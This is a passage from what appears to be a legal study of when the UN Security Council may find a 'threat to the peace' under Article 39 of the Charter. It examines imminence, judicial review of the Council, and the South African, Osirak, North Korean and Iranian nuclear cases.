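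That last meaning is probably the best compromise the text allows. The Council needs some present facts, such as a declared intention or a programme under way, and those facts must amount to a danger, not just a concern. None of the three phrases sets a deadline for the danger to materialise.

### Imminence and self-defence

The term "imminent" came into this debate from the law of self-defence. In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers have since treated this as the test for striking before an attack. Article 51 of the Charter looks stricter, because it preserves the right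 of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether it ever allows a state to strike first.

The test is strict because a state acting in self-defence decides alone. It judges its own case, often on secret intelligence, and uses force that would otherwise be illegal. Imminence explains why it could not wait for anyone else to decide. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows what happens when states relax the condition. Scholtz (2004) classes it as pre-emptive defence, unlike the attack on Afghanistan in 2001, for which the United States claimed a form of self-defence. (The formal American and British case on Iraq relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions.)

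A threatened state that has time to spare is supposed to go to the Security Council, where no member can order measures alone. Under Article 51, a state's right to defend itself lasts only until the Council has taken the necessary measures. It would be strange to design a system of collective security in which the Council also had to wait until an attack was imminent. Its power would then begin at about the moment when the threatened state could lawfully act without it, and nobody could lawfully use coercion any earlier.

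Strict conditions make more sense for the use of force than for the Article 39 determination, which comes before every measure. The case for importing the test is that a determination can lead to war under Article 42, and it matters little to a country facing bombing whether one government chose it or nine members of the Council did. But the same determination can also lead to an arms embargo or a travel ban. A test strict enough for bombing would make it impossible to stop the sale of nerve gas equipment while the factory was being built, when an embargo would do most good.

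Schott (2008), in *Chapter VII as Exception*, takes another route, comparing Chapter VII to a national government's emergency powers. Rulers who may set aside the normal rules in an emergency will be tempted to see emergencies everywhere, so national law often requires that the emergency be present. Coffey reports that Schott would therefore keep proximity and imminence as parts of a threat determination. This is a sensible warning about how institutions behave, but it is a proposal for reform. Article 39 does not contain the word "emergency", and Schott acknowledges that the Council paid no attention to imminence in the Lockerbie affair.

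A bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988, killing 270 people. The United States and the United Kingdom accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over. In resolution 748 of March 1992, more than three years after the bombing, the Council determined that Libya was threatening international peace by failing to show through concrete actions that it had renounced terrorism and by failing to respond fully to earlier requests. The Council identified no coming attack, but inferred a future danger from Libya's record and its refusal to cooperate.

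### What courts have said about the Council's discretion

Libya asked the International Court of Justice to declare that it had no duty to extradite its nationals, and to restrain the United States and the United Kingdom from using force or threats against it (Zubel 1999, *The Lockerbie Controversy*). It relied on the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft, which lets a state prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them. The treaty claim gave the Court a dispute between states to decide, though the underlying issue was whether the Security Council could override such a treaty.

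In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether members had to help pay for peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East, after France, the Soviet Union and others had refused. The Court advised that they had to. It added that when the UN takes action that can fairly be called appropriate for one of its purposes, the action is presumed to be within its powers.

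A presumption can in principle be rebutted, so the Court accepted that the UN's powers have limits. Martenczuk thinks the remark was more a statement of judicial policy, a promise not to strike down decisions lightly, than a standard of review. The remark also gives little support to the objection that a danger is too distant, because prevention is one of the listed purposes and an early measure can easily be described as appropriate for it.

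In April 1992 the Court refused Libya interim protection. The Council had adopted resolution 748 a few days after the hearings, and the Court held that, prima facie, all the parties had to carry it out even if it conflicted with the Montreal Convention. The Court did not rule on whether there had been a threat to the peace. Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote that the Council had to exercise its powers in line with well-established principles of international law. Ahmed El-Kosheri, dissenting, suggested that ignoring a binding Chapter VII resolution would itself be a threat to the peace. On that view, the Council's response to one threat could create a second.

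In February 1998 the Court found that it had jurisdiction. It also rejected the argument that the Council's resolutions had made Libya's claims inadmissible, because Libya had filed them before resolution 748. An article published by Global Policy Forum compares the Court's position with that of the US Supreme Court, which assumed the power to decide whether other branches of government had exceeded their powers. The International Court did not decide whether it had a similar power over the Council, and the parties ended the case by agreement in 2003 without a judgment on the merits.

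The fullest judicial discussion comes from the criminal tribunal that the Council set up for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, the first person to stand trial there, argued that the Council had no power to create it. In October 1995 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber decided that it could examine this argument, since otherwise it could not know whether it was a lawful court. The Chamber held that the Charter does not make the Council "unbound by law". It considered a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, but held that the Council did not have "totally unfettered discretion" in determining one and had to stay at least within the UN's purposes and principles.

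This clearly rejects Kelsen's view in its purest form. But the chamber did not have to say where the limits were, because there had been fighting in Yugoslavia for years and a threat to the peace obviously existed. Judge Sidhwa, in a separate opinion, came closest to a usable standard. He wrote that the Council could not act on "whims or purely capricious considerations", and approved the tribunal's creation because the Council had properly appraised the evidence. That standard would stop the Council from acting on an invented danger, but not on a well-documented one that was twenty years away.

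Two years later, in the case of Joseph Kanyabashi, judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda deferred more to the Council. They agreed that Chapter VII bound the Council, but held that courts could not review the Council's assessment of a threat because it involved social and political factors that judges could not weigh objectively.

### What review could achieve in practice

A government cannot sue the Council in any court. *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* points out that the International Court hears cases only between states. The Court can give an advisory opinion on the Council's conduct if the General Assembly or the Council asks for one, but such opinions are not binding. A state that wants to contest a threat determination would therefore have to find a treaty that lets it sue one of the governments behind the resolution, as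 Libya did. Even if it won, the judgment would bind only the parties to the case.

Regional courts have had more effect, though on a different question. In the Kadi case of 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled the European rules implementing the Council's sanctions on people linked to al-Qaeda, because the rules infringed fundamental rights. The court reviewed how Europe treated individuals and did not ask whether al-Qaeda was a threat to the peace. Finlay, in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, describes the result as a direct conflict between European governments' duties to the UN and to the European Union. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to look into complaints from people on the sanctions list.

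*Judicial Review of Security Council Decisions* (Wolfrum 2017), a report for an association of international lawyers, also concentrates on sanctions against individuals. Wolfrum takes it as settled that the Council must act within the Charter and respect human rights and due process. If the Council had frozen the bank account of an engineer from the nerve gas factory, the engineer might get a hearing by relying on these requirements, but the government that owned the factory could not use them to argue that its weapons were still too far off to be a threat.

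Governments can also refuse to comply. Article 25 requires states to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and some lawyers, including Antonios Tzanakopoulos in a 2011 book on disobeying the Council, read this phrase as leaving states free to disregard decisions that exceed the Council's powers. The argument is risky because each government would be judging for itself, but it can work when many governments use it together. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying the sanctions on Libya that September unless the United States and the United Kingdom accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments agreed to hold one in the Netherlands.

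## How did the Council respond to the South African and North Korean nuclear programmes?

No court has settled how near a danger must be to count as a threat to the peace, so the best evidence is what the Security Council did when governments were building nuclear weapons. It dealt with South Africa in 1977 and with North Korea from 1993. Between those cases, it judged an attack on an Iraqi reactor that the attacker said would be used to make bombs.

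### The arms embargo on South Africa

By 1977 South Africa's white minority government was using extensive violence to preserve apartheid, its system of racial rule. Police had killed hundreds of people since the Soweto uprising of June 1976, the army had fought in Angola, and in October 1977 the government banned opposition groups and newspapers. On 31 October the Council said in resolution 417 that it was convinced the repression "will certainly lead to violent conflict and racial conflagration". The Council has rarely made a prediction so confidently, but it made no determination under Article 39 in that resolution and did not invoke Chapter VII. On the same day France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed three stronger drafts from the Council's African members.

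They accepted a compromise four days later. In resolution 418, the UN Security Council (1977) unanimously imposed an arms embargo on South Africa under Chapter VII, its first mandatory sanctions against a UN member (Southern Rhodesia, the earlier target, was not a member). In the preamble, the Council referred to South Africa's military build-up and its attacks on neighbouring states, and wrote that it was "gravely concerned that South Africa is at the threshold of producing nuclear weapons".

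In paragraph 1, having regard to the government's "policies and acts", the Council determined that "the acquisition by South Africa of arms and related matériel" was a threat to international peace and security. South Africa was already acquiring weapons and had recently used such weapons across its borders. The Council dealt separately with the nuclear weapons South Africa was trying to build, although "arms" arguably included them. When it set up a committee to supervise the embargo that December, in resolution 421, it repeated the finding about arms but did not mention the nuclear threshold.

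Trade probably explains this wording better than any theory of Article 39. The three Western permanent members did a lot of business with South Africa and opposed general economic sanctions, which would have been the natural remedy if the Council had found that apartheid itself was the threat. An arms embargo was enough if the threat was the acquisition of arms.

In paragraph 4 the Council nevertheless forbade all states to help South Africa develop or build nuclear weapons. It used its binding powers against an unfinished bomb, based on a finding about arms in general. Article 41 does not require each measure to match the exact fact that the Council has called a threat. The Council can therefore act against an unfinished weapon in this way, but only if the government building it is already a threat for some other reason.

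The Council's estimate of the nuclear programme turned out to be good. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that the country had decided in 1974 to develop a small deterrent, had built six nuclear devices and had later dismantled them. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to use it. By then South African engineers had a bomb mechanism but not the highly enriched uranium for it. They had enough for a first device in 1979, about two years after the resolution, and completed all six while the embargo was in force.

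In November 1977, construction at the site was well advanced and the Council roughly knew this, but it based its finding on South Africa's present conduct. This is only weak evidence that members thought a future bomb could not qualify as a threat to the peace. South African troops were already crossing borders, so members did not need to decide that question.

### Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor

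On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was helping Iraq to build near Baghdad. The reactor, which Iraq called Tamuz, was in the final stages of construction. Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the UN Security Council on 12 June that "a threat of nuclear obliteration was being developed" against his country, that diplomacy had failed to stop it, and that Israel had acted in self-defence.

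Blum's phrase "being developed" precisely describes a prospective threat. But Israel used the argument to justify bombing the reactor after it had done so, not to ask the Council to determine that Iraq's programme was a threat. Iraq did ask the Council to impose mandatory sanctions on Israel under Chapter VII. It had also written to the Council in July 1980 to warn that Israel might bomb the reactor.

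Much of the debate was about whether Osirak had been dangerous at all. The main testimony came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to ensure that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iraq had accepted safeguards as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, reported that inspectors had visited in January 1981 and accounted for all the nuclear material there.

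At the UN Security Council's *2282nd meeting* (1981), France argued in technical detail that Iraq's reactor could not have produced a bomb. Its ambassador, Jacques Leprette, said that inspectors would notice if Iraq diverted the enriched uranium fuel, and that the fuel was no longer suitable for explosives once it had been in the reactor core. To make plutonium instead, Iraq would have to rebuild the installation and handle several tons of dangerously radioactive material, which Leprette said others would discover before it could succeed. He added that it would be absurd for a country that wanted a bomb to start with this type of reactor. France had an interest in defending a reactor it had sold, but it also knew the design well because it ran the originals at Saclay, near Paris.

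Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu, thought the raid was an act of aggression under Article 39 and wanted sanctions on Israel. He pointed out that Israel, unlike Iraq, had not joined the treaty and did not open its nuclear facilities to inspection. The United States voted to condemn the attack, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said it did so only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. This left open the possibility that the reactor had been a real danger.

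All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)* on 19 June. The Council condemned the Israeli raid and said it had created a "danger to international peace and security" and could "at any time explode the situation in the area". It also called the raid a serious threat to the safeguards system, recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and noted that the IAEA considered the safeguards satisfactory.

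The only danger to peace that the Council identified was therefore the reaction to the reactor. Even there it stopped short of Article 39, since it wrote "danger", did not mention Chapter VII and imposed no sanctions. Nor did it hold that an unfinished weapon can never be a threat. It accepted the inspectors' evidence that there was no weapon on the way, so the question did not arise. (After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had later run a secret weapons programme elsewhere.)

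Karimi (2026), in *Armed Attack on (Military) Nuclear Programs*, counts Osirak among five cases since 1962 in which states used force over another country's alleged nuclear weapons programme or, in Cuba's case, over missiles delivered from abroad. The most recent is the Israeli and American bombing of Iran in June 2025. Karimi concludes that such a programme cannot in itself be a threat to the peace that justifies a pre-emptive attack. According to Karimi, governments used to reject these attacks consistently and are now divided, but not enough to create a new exception to the ban on force. Karimi's conclusion concerns governments acting alone and leaves open whether the Council could find that the same programme threatens the peace.

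### The general statement of 1992

The Council's summit statement of 31 January 1992 was much firmer on weapons than on economic and ecological instability. The members declared that the proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". They committed to preventing the spread of technology "related to the research for or production of such weapons", and promised "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified them of violations.

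Read literally, this covers a facility still under construction, since research and production come before any usable weapon, and the members used the present tense and the vocabulary of Article 39. But it was a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all members and orders nobody to do anything, and it named no country. The Council repeated the first of these sentences in later resolutions, including resolution 1540, but still decided on each national programme separately. North Korea was the first test of the members' promise.

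### North Korea leaves the treaty

In early 1993 IAEA inspectors suspected that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and asked to see two undeclared sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council on 1 April, the kind of notification the 1992 statement had envisaged.

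The Council adopted resolution 825 on 11 May. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Pakistan abstained (UN Security Council, 1993). The resolution "called upon" North Korea to reconsider the withdrawal and honour its obligations, urged other states to help, and said that the Council would consider further action if necessary. It did not mention Chapter VII or call the situation a threat. China explained that North Korea should settle the matter through direct talks with the IAEA, the United States and South Korea.

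North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 again announced that it was leaving the treaty.

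The IAEA reported North Korea's case to the Council in February 2003. The members discussed it privately in April without issuing even a statement. They were also silent in February 2005, when North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2006) reported that, as of July 2006, the Council had last formally addressed North Korea in a 1998 press statement, after a missile flew over Japan, and had passed no resolution on it for thirteen years.

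A finding about a future weapon would have been most useful in this period, when the programme was running, no inspectors were in the country and, for part of the time, North Korea may not have had a working bomb. China wanted to keep the matter out of the Council and in talks, which it hosted in Beijing from 2003. The United States also contributed to the Council's silence. It invaded Iraq in March 2003, did not want a second crisis and chose to negotiate. By August, China and the United States were in the six-party talks with Japan, Russia and the two Koreas.

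### Missile launches and a missing reference to Chapter VII

On 5 July 2006, local time, North Korea fired seven missiles into the seas around it, including a long-range Taepodong-2. Japan quickly produced a draft resolution with binding obligations under Chapter VII and a ban on exporting strategic materials to North Korea. According to Security Council Report's *Update Report No.3*, thirteen of the fifteen members seemed ready to accept it, but China and Russia were not. They first proposed a presidential statement, and then a weaker resolution of their own.

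JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts compromise resolution putting sanctions on North Korea* (2006) reported that China had said it would veto any resolution under Chapter VII. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom dropped the reference to Chapter VII, and on 15 July all fifteen members voted for the revised resolution.

In *Resolution 1695 (2006)*, the Security Council repeated the general finding of resolution 1540, which covers missiles as well as the weapons they can carry. It expressed "grave concern" about the launches themselves and said that such launches "jeopardize peace, stability and security in the region and beyond". It demanded that North Korea suspend its missile programme and required other states to keep missile technology and money from reaching it.

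Council members interpreted the resolution on North Korea's launches differently. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *5490th meeting* (2006), Japan's vice-minister, Shintaro Ito, called its measures binding on North Korea and all other states. The American ambassador, John Bolton, said that the Council was affirming that the launches "threaten international peace and security", and cited resolution 1540 in support. His wording was slightly stronger than the resolution's, which used "jeopardize". JURIST treated the resolution as non-binding because it did not invoke Chapter VII. Under the Namibia opinion, Ito was probably right that the measures were binding, but the Council can make a binding demand without determining that a threat to the peace exists under Article 39.

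France gave the most forward-looking reasons. Its ambassador listed facts that were dangerous in combination: North Korea claimed to have nuclear weapons, its missiles could carry them, it was trying to extend the missiles' range, and it sold missiles abroad. He concluded that the Council had a duty to ensure that governments acted together to prevent North Korea from developing its programmes further.

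China and Russia spoke mainly about diplomacy. Wang Guangya, the Chinese ambassador, said China had opposed forcing through a vote that would aggravate the situation and create "enormous obstacles" for the six-party talks. Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, wanted a firm but carefully measured response and said a presidential statement would have been the best format.

North Korea's ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, denied that the Council had any business debating the launches, which he described as routine military exercises. He argued that North Korean missiles kept the peace, because without them the United States would already have attacked. The Council cannot refute this claim of deterrence simply by counting missiles. Pak also rejected the resolution in under 45 minutes, and Bolton congratulated him on a world record.

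### The first nuclear test

On 3 October 2006 North Korea announced that it would carry out a nuclear test. Three days later the Council's president read out a statement in which the UN Security Council (2006) stressed that a test "would represent a clear threat to international peace and security". The Council had thus decided in advance how it would classify a test. It also urged North Korea not to go ahead, as UN News' *DPR Korea* reported.

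A strict reader of Article 39 could take that "would" to suggest that preparations for a test were not yet a threat, but it is weak evidence. The statement was meant as a warning, so it had to give North Korea a chance to back down. Members who thought that North Korea was already a threat could also agree to it without contradicting themselves.

North Korea announced on 9 October that it had carried out the test. Reuters' footage *International community condemns reported North Korean nuclear test* (2006) shows the British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, reminding reporters that the Council had already said a test would be a threat, and adding that "it follows that action under chapter 7 is what is appropriate".

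On 14 October 2006 all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 1718 (2006)*. It banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programmes, and banned exports of luxury goods to the country. The Council also demanded that North Korea conduct no more tests and retract its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, about which the Council had said nothing in 2003. It acted under Chapter VII and, as China and Russia wanted, cited Article 41. China voted in favour but said it did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo.

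The UN Security Council expressed concern that "the test claimed by the DPRK" (North Korea) had raised tension in the region and elsewhere, and continued, "determining therefore that there is a clear threat". Read literally, this odd wording makes the tension the reason for finding a threat. The members may not have given the grammar much thought, but it fits the idea that other states' reactions can supply the present fact that Article 39 requires.

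The Council referred to the test as "claimed". The explosion was less than a tenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and some experts wondered whether it had been nuclear at all. The United States publicly confirmed that it was nuclear on 16 October, two days after the vote. The Council had acted on the claim, the explosion and the alarm they caused, without waiting for that confirmation.

### Why the finding came so late

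The Council determined that North Korea was a threat to the peace in October 2006, thirteen years after first appealing to it and five days after its nuclear test. One possible legal explanation is that members believed Article 39 applies only once a weapon exists, or once its owner has demonstrated it. On that view, they could only appeal to North Korea in 1993 and warn it in early October 2006, and could not act until after the test. Jones Parry's "it follows" seems to support this explanation.

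The debates of July 2006 are hard to reconcile with the view that Chapter VII required a nuclear test. If thirteen members were ready to use Chapter VII over missile launches, most of the Council cannot have held that view. It would have given China and Russia a strong argument against Japan's draft, but neither mentioned it when explaining its vote. On 31 July both also voted for a resolution on Iran under Article 40, which is part of Chapter VII, although Iran had not tested a weapon. Jones Parry based the need for action on the Council's own warning, so his remark concerns the Council keeping its word and is little evidence of what the Charter requires.

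Chinese and Russian politics therefore explains more, especially for July 2006, when the threat of a Chinese veto is documented. The nuclear test then changed the politics. China had publicly urged North Korea not to conduct it, and its foreign ministry afterwards called it "brazen". The test also made it much harder to hope that North Korea's 2005 claims were a bluff. American policy was partly to blame for the Council's silence in 2003.

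This limits what either side can take from the case. A government that wants a strict reading of Article 39 cannot rely much on the Council's failure to make a finding before October 2006, because one member's threatened veto does not show what the Charter allows. But supporters of early action have no precedent here either. The thirteen members who were ready to act in July were responding to missiles that North Korea had already launched, and its government said it had nuclear warheads. Nobody proposed a text calling North Korea a threat while its programme had yet to produce a weapon.

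### The sanctions in 2026

North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017, and the Council tightened the sanctions repeatedly, most recently in December 2017. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in May 2022. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored compliance. Later that year the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. The sanctions have no expiry date and remain in force in 2026, but the Council no longer has independent experts to report on who is breaking them. In its first report, in 2025, the new team accused Russia of breaking the sanctions by importing North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine.

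## Did the Council ever determine that Iran's nuclear programme was a threat to the peace?

On 31 July 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. It imposed sanctions that December and tightened them three times by 2010. The Council did not state in any of these resolutions that Iran or its nuclear programme was a threat to international peace and security. Lawyers disagree about whether it made that finding implicitly. The answer is relevant to future dangers because Iran had no nuclear weapon when the Council acted and may not have been trying to build one.

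### Five resolutions and a settlement

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 3 to 5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for a bomb, and the same centrifuges can do both. An enrichment plant, like the factory that might make nerve gas or pesticide, can therefore serve a military or a civilian purpose. Iran hid much of its nuclear work from the IAEA for nearly twenty years, until an exile group exposed its plant at Natanz in 2002. In September 2005 the agency's board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it asked the director general to report the case to the Council.

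According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1696 (2006)*, fourteen members voted for the July demand and only Qatar voted against it. Qatar later explained that it had wanted to give Iran more time to study an offer from China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The six countries had proposed help with civilian reactors and guaranteed fuel if Iran suspended enrichment.

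| Resolution | Vote | Charter basis | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696, 31 July 2006 | 14 to 1 | Article 40 | Iran must suspend enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) |
| 1737, 23 December 2006 | 15 to 0 | Article 41 | Iran must also suspend heavy-water projects; states must block sensitive nuclear and missile goods and freeze listed assets |
| 1747, 24 March 2007 | 15 to 0 | Article 41 | Iran may not export arms; more names on the asset freeze, including Bank Sepah |
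| 1803, 3 March 2008 | 14 to 0, Indonesia abstaining | Article 41 | Wider export bans; travel bans on named individuals |
| 1929, 9 June 2010 | 12 to 2, Lebanon abstaining | Article 41 | No sales of heavy weapons to Iran; a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
| 2231, 20 July 2015 | 15 to 0 | Article 41, cited only in particular paragraphs | Earlier sanctions end on conditions and can return |

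In September 2008 the Council also adopted resolution 1835, a short text that reaffirmed the earlier demands and added no sanctions.

In all five resolutions in the table up to 2010, the Council said it was "concerned by the proliferation risks presented by the Iranian nuclear programme". From December 2006 it also expressed concern about Iran's noncompliance. In resolution 1747, for example, the UN Security Council (2007) was concerned by the risks "and, in this context, by Iran's continuing failure" to meet the IAEA board's requirements and to comply with earlier resolutions. It then said it was mindful of its primary responsibility for peace and security, and moved directly to Article 41.

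None of the six resolutions expressly determines that Iran's nuclear programme was a threat to the peace. Nor did the Council repeat in them its general statement of 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens the peace, which it had used on North Korea. The preamble to resolution 1803, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Restrictions on Iran's Proliferation-Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (2008), has thirteen paragraphs and mentions states' trading rights and guidance to banks, but it does not contain the word "threat".

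### Why the word is missing

The Council almost certainly left this determination out of resolution 1737 deliberately. Ten weeks earlier, the same fifteen governments had found a "clear threat" in the North Korean case, so they knew the wording and were willing to use it.

According to John Burroughs, who wrote about the drafts of resolution 1696 at the time, earlier versions referred to Article 39 and described the Council as "mindful" of the threat from Iran's programme. Both references were later removed. Russia reportedly wanted Article 39 out because a finding under it might later help someone justify a war. Burroughs is quoted in the comments on *Reforming UN Security Council Nuclear Sanctions Practice*, a guest post by Butt on an arms control law blog, which criticises the Council for punishing Iran but not India, Pakistan and Israel, which had built bombs.

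The members negotiated in private, and the lawyer Tyler Cullis, who supplied the Burroughs piece, conceded that outsiders have no record of those talks. Russia's public conduct is consistent with this account, however. At the UN Security Council's *5647th meeting* (2007), which adopted resolution 1747, Russia's Vitaly Churkin said it was "very important" that the sanctions rested on Article 41 and so precluded the use of force. Four years earlier, the United States and the United Kingdom had cited old Council resolutions when they went to war in Iraq, and Russia could reasonably wonder whether they would use a new one to justify force against Iran.

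The members gave very different accounts of the decision. The American delegate, Mr. Wolff, said the Council had acted against "what is clearly a grave threat to international peace and security", and later that this was what "we all feel". Congo's ambassador thought the matter was "basically and only" about compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before voting in favour, South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, whose country held the Council's presidency that month, said that if the sponsors really believed the programme was a threat, they should have asked the Council to decide on a draft that concentrated on that. He complained that they had instead acted as if the Iranian government itself were the threat.

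Kumalo's speech counts against the view that the finding was obvious. His delegation supported the sanctions, had read the text closely and had proposed amendments to it, but did not think the Council had been asked to decide whether the nuclear programme was a threat.

### Can the Council find a threat without writing it down?

The simplest argument for an implied determination is that sanctions are lawful only after a finding under Article 39. Nobody suggested that Iran's centrifuges were a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so if the Council meant to act lawfully, it must have found a threat, just as it must have found one in Libya in February 2011.

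The United Kingdom had made this argument before, in March 1998, when the Council imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia over the violence in Kosovo. As with Iran, the Council acted under Chapter VII without expressly finding a threat to the peace in its resolution (1160). The British delegate said that by acting under Chapter VII the Council considered the situation a threat. Cullis found that odd because Russia and China had refused to accept that wording. Butt, a physicist, replied that if the two governments objected to the finding, they should not have agreed to use a chapter whose title refers to threats to the peace.

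Butt's argument is stronger, because a government that votes for sanctions cannot easily deny the one fact that makes them legal. But the argument holds only if Russia and China accepted that sanctions require a finding of a threat to the peace, and they may not have. Cullis reports Nico Krisch's suggestion that they were trying to separate Article 41 from Article 42, so that the Council would have to make an express determination before authorizing force but not before imposing sanctions. On that account, the Iran resolutions show a new practice. Separating the two would be a strange reading of Article 39, which mentions both articles together, and neither government seems to have defended it openly.

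Even if the Council implicitly found a threat to the peace, it is hard to say what the threat was. It may have been the enrichment programme, Iran's refusal to obey, or the danger that someone would attack Iran. The words "in this context" tie the disobedience to the proliferation risks without ranking them. However, the Council promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment and reprocessing, and it wrote in resolution 1803 that it wanted to "constrain Iran's development of sensitive technologies". Both suggest that the Council cared about more than being obeyed.

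The most likely implied finding is that the threat combined Iran's ongoing enrichment, which inspectors could not confirm was peaceful, with the future danger it might create. If the Council had stated this finding explicitly, it would be an important precedent for acting early. A lawyer can cite Iran to show that the Council will use Article 41 against an unfinished and uncertain weapons capability, but has to guess what the Council thought the threat was.

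### "Risks" and the Article 40 argument

Coffey thinks the Council made no valid finding, express or implied. In Coffey's view, a "risk" falls short of a "threat" and belongs with the situations "likely to endanger" peace that the Charter leaves to Chapter VI. Orakhelashvili reads the resolutions similarly. He writes that the Council's "rhetoric goes very near to the area covered by Article 39" but never enters that area, because the members knew they had no valid case for using the article. Daniel Joyner, the international lawyer who hosted Butt's post, agreed only in part. He wrote that an article by Cullis had persuaded him that the question had more substance than he had thought.

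The point about wording has some merit. A proliferation risk is the chance that material or know-how will end up in a weapon. The risk is that a means of harm will come into existence, which is a step further from the harm itself than an ordinary threat. Orakhelashvili's explanation of the members' motives is less convincing. If Russia wanted the word out because it feared a war, the omission reflects the expected consequences of the finding and is very little evidence of whether the members thought it was true.

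Coffey also argues that resolution 1696, the first in the series, exceeded the Council's powers and did not bind Iran. Under Article 40, provisional measures must be "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned", but the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, which Iran claimed a right to do for peaceful purposes. If Coffey is right, Iran's refusal was lawful and the Council could not treat it as a threat when it imposed sanctions in December.

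This is too broad a reading of the "without prejudice" clause. A ceasefire stops an army from exercising any right it has to fight for territory, yet it is the standard provisional measure because it leaves open who owns the territory. A suspension of enrichment can likewise leave open whether Iran has a right to enrich. If Article 40 forbade even temporary interference with a state's rights, the Council could order a state to do only what it was already obliged to do.

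A better objection is that a suspension lasting more than nine years begins to look like a decision about the right. The Council first set Iran a deadline of one month, but the demand stayed in force until January 2016. Article 40, however, was the basis for only the first five months. In resolution 1737 the Council imposed the suspension again under Article 41, which has no clause protecting the parties' rights, claims or position. From then on, Coffey's case depends much more on the absence of a determination than on Article 40.

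Article 40 provides for steps the Council may take before it decides on measures under Article 39. Butt also found it odd that the Council instead used Article 40 as a warning before turning to Article 41, without visibly acting under Article 39 in between. Cullis thought the tactic was sensible because the United States had trouble persuading even the Europeans to go to the Council, and a provisional demand that Iran would probably ignore was the surest way to win Russian and Chinese support for sanctions later.

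### A legal dispute, or a matter for the Council?

Coffey complains more broadly that the Iranian case was really a legal dispute, which belonged before arbitrators or the International Court of Justice. Iran and the IAEA disagreed about what Iran's safeguards agreement required and what counted as non-compliance. On Coffey's account, the Council took the agency's side and imposed its terms. The thesis opens with a remark by Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, that "we should not really tinker around about legalities", and Coffey plainly blames this attitude for the trouble.

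Article 1 of the Charter gives this argument some support. It says that the UN should settle disputes "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law", and Coffey cites the lawyers Gill and Schweigman for the view that the Council may not dictate the terms of a settlement. But the quoted phrase governs peaceful settlement and does not appear in the earlier part of the sentence, which covers collective measures against threats. Whether it restricted the Council in 2006 depends on whether the Council was settling a dispute or acting against a threat, and that depends on whether there was a threat. The presence of a legal question is not enough to decide this, since almost every crisis that reaches the Council involves one.

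Coffey also invokes Article 2(7), which protects domestic affairs except against enforcement measures. The appeals judges in the *Tadić* case said that provisional measures under Article 40 are not enforcement, so on this view the Council could not use them to interfere with an Iranian enrichment plant. But Iran had promised other governments by treaty that it would keep its nuclear material in peaceful use and let inspectors check. A government can hardly call its compliance with such a promise a purely domestic matter.

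### Iran's objections and Article 103

Iran rejected the Council's authority from the beginning. According to the United Nations, its representative told the Council in July 2006 that the programme posed no threat and that the Council's involvement was therefore "void of any legal basis". The foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, made the argument most fully in March 2007. He pointed out that the IAEA had accounted for all of Iran's declared nuclear material and had spent more than 2,100 person-days inspecting its facilities. He said nobody could expect the agency to prove a negative. He also argued, citing the Namibia opinion, that Article 25 requires states to obey only decisions that accord with the Charter.

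When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, the Council called on both sides to stop fighting but did not tell Iraq to withdraw. Mottaki said in his speech that if Iran had complied, it would still be asking for its territory back. He also recalled that Western governments had tried to have the Council condemn Iran as a danger to peace when it nationalized its oil industry. These complaints explain why Iran put so little trust in a finding that depended on the Council's judgment, though they do not bear on the meaning of Article 39.

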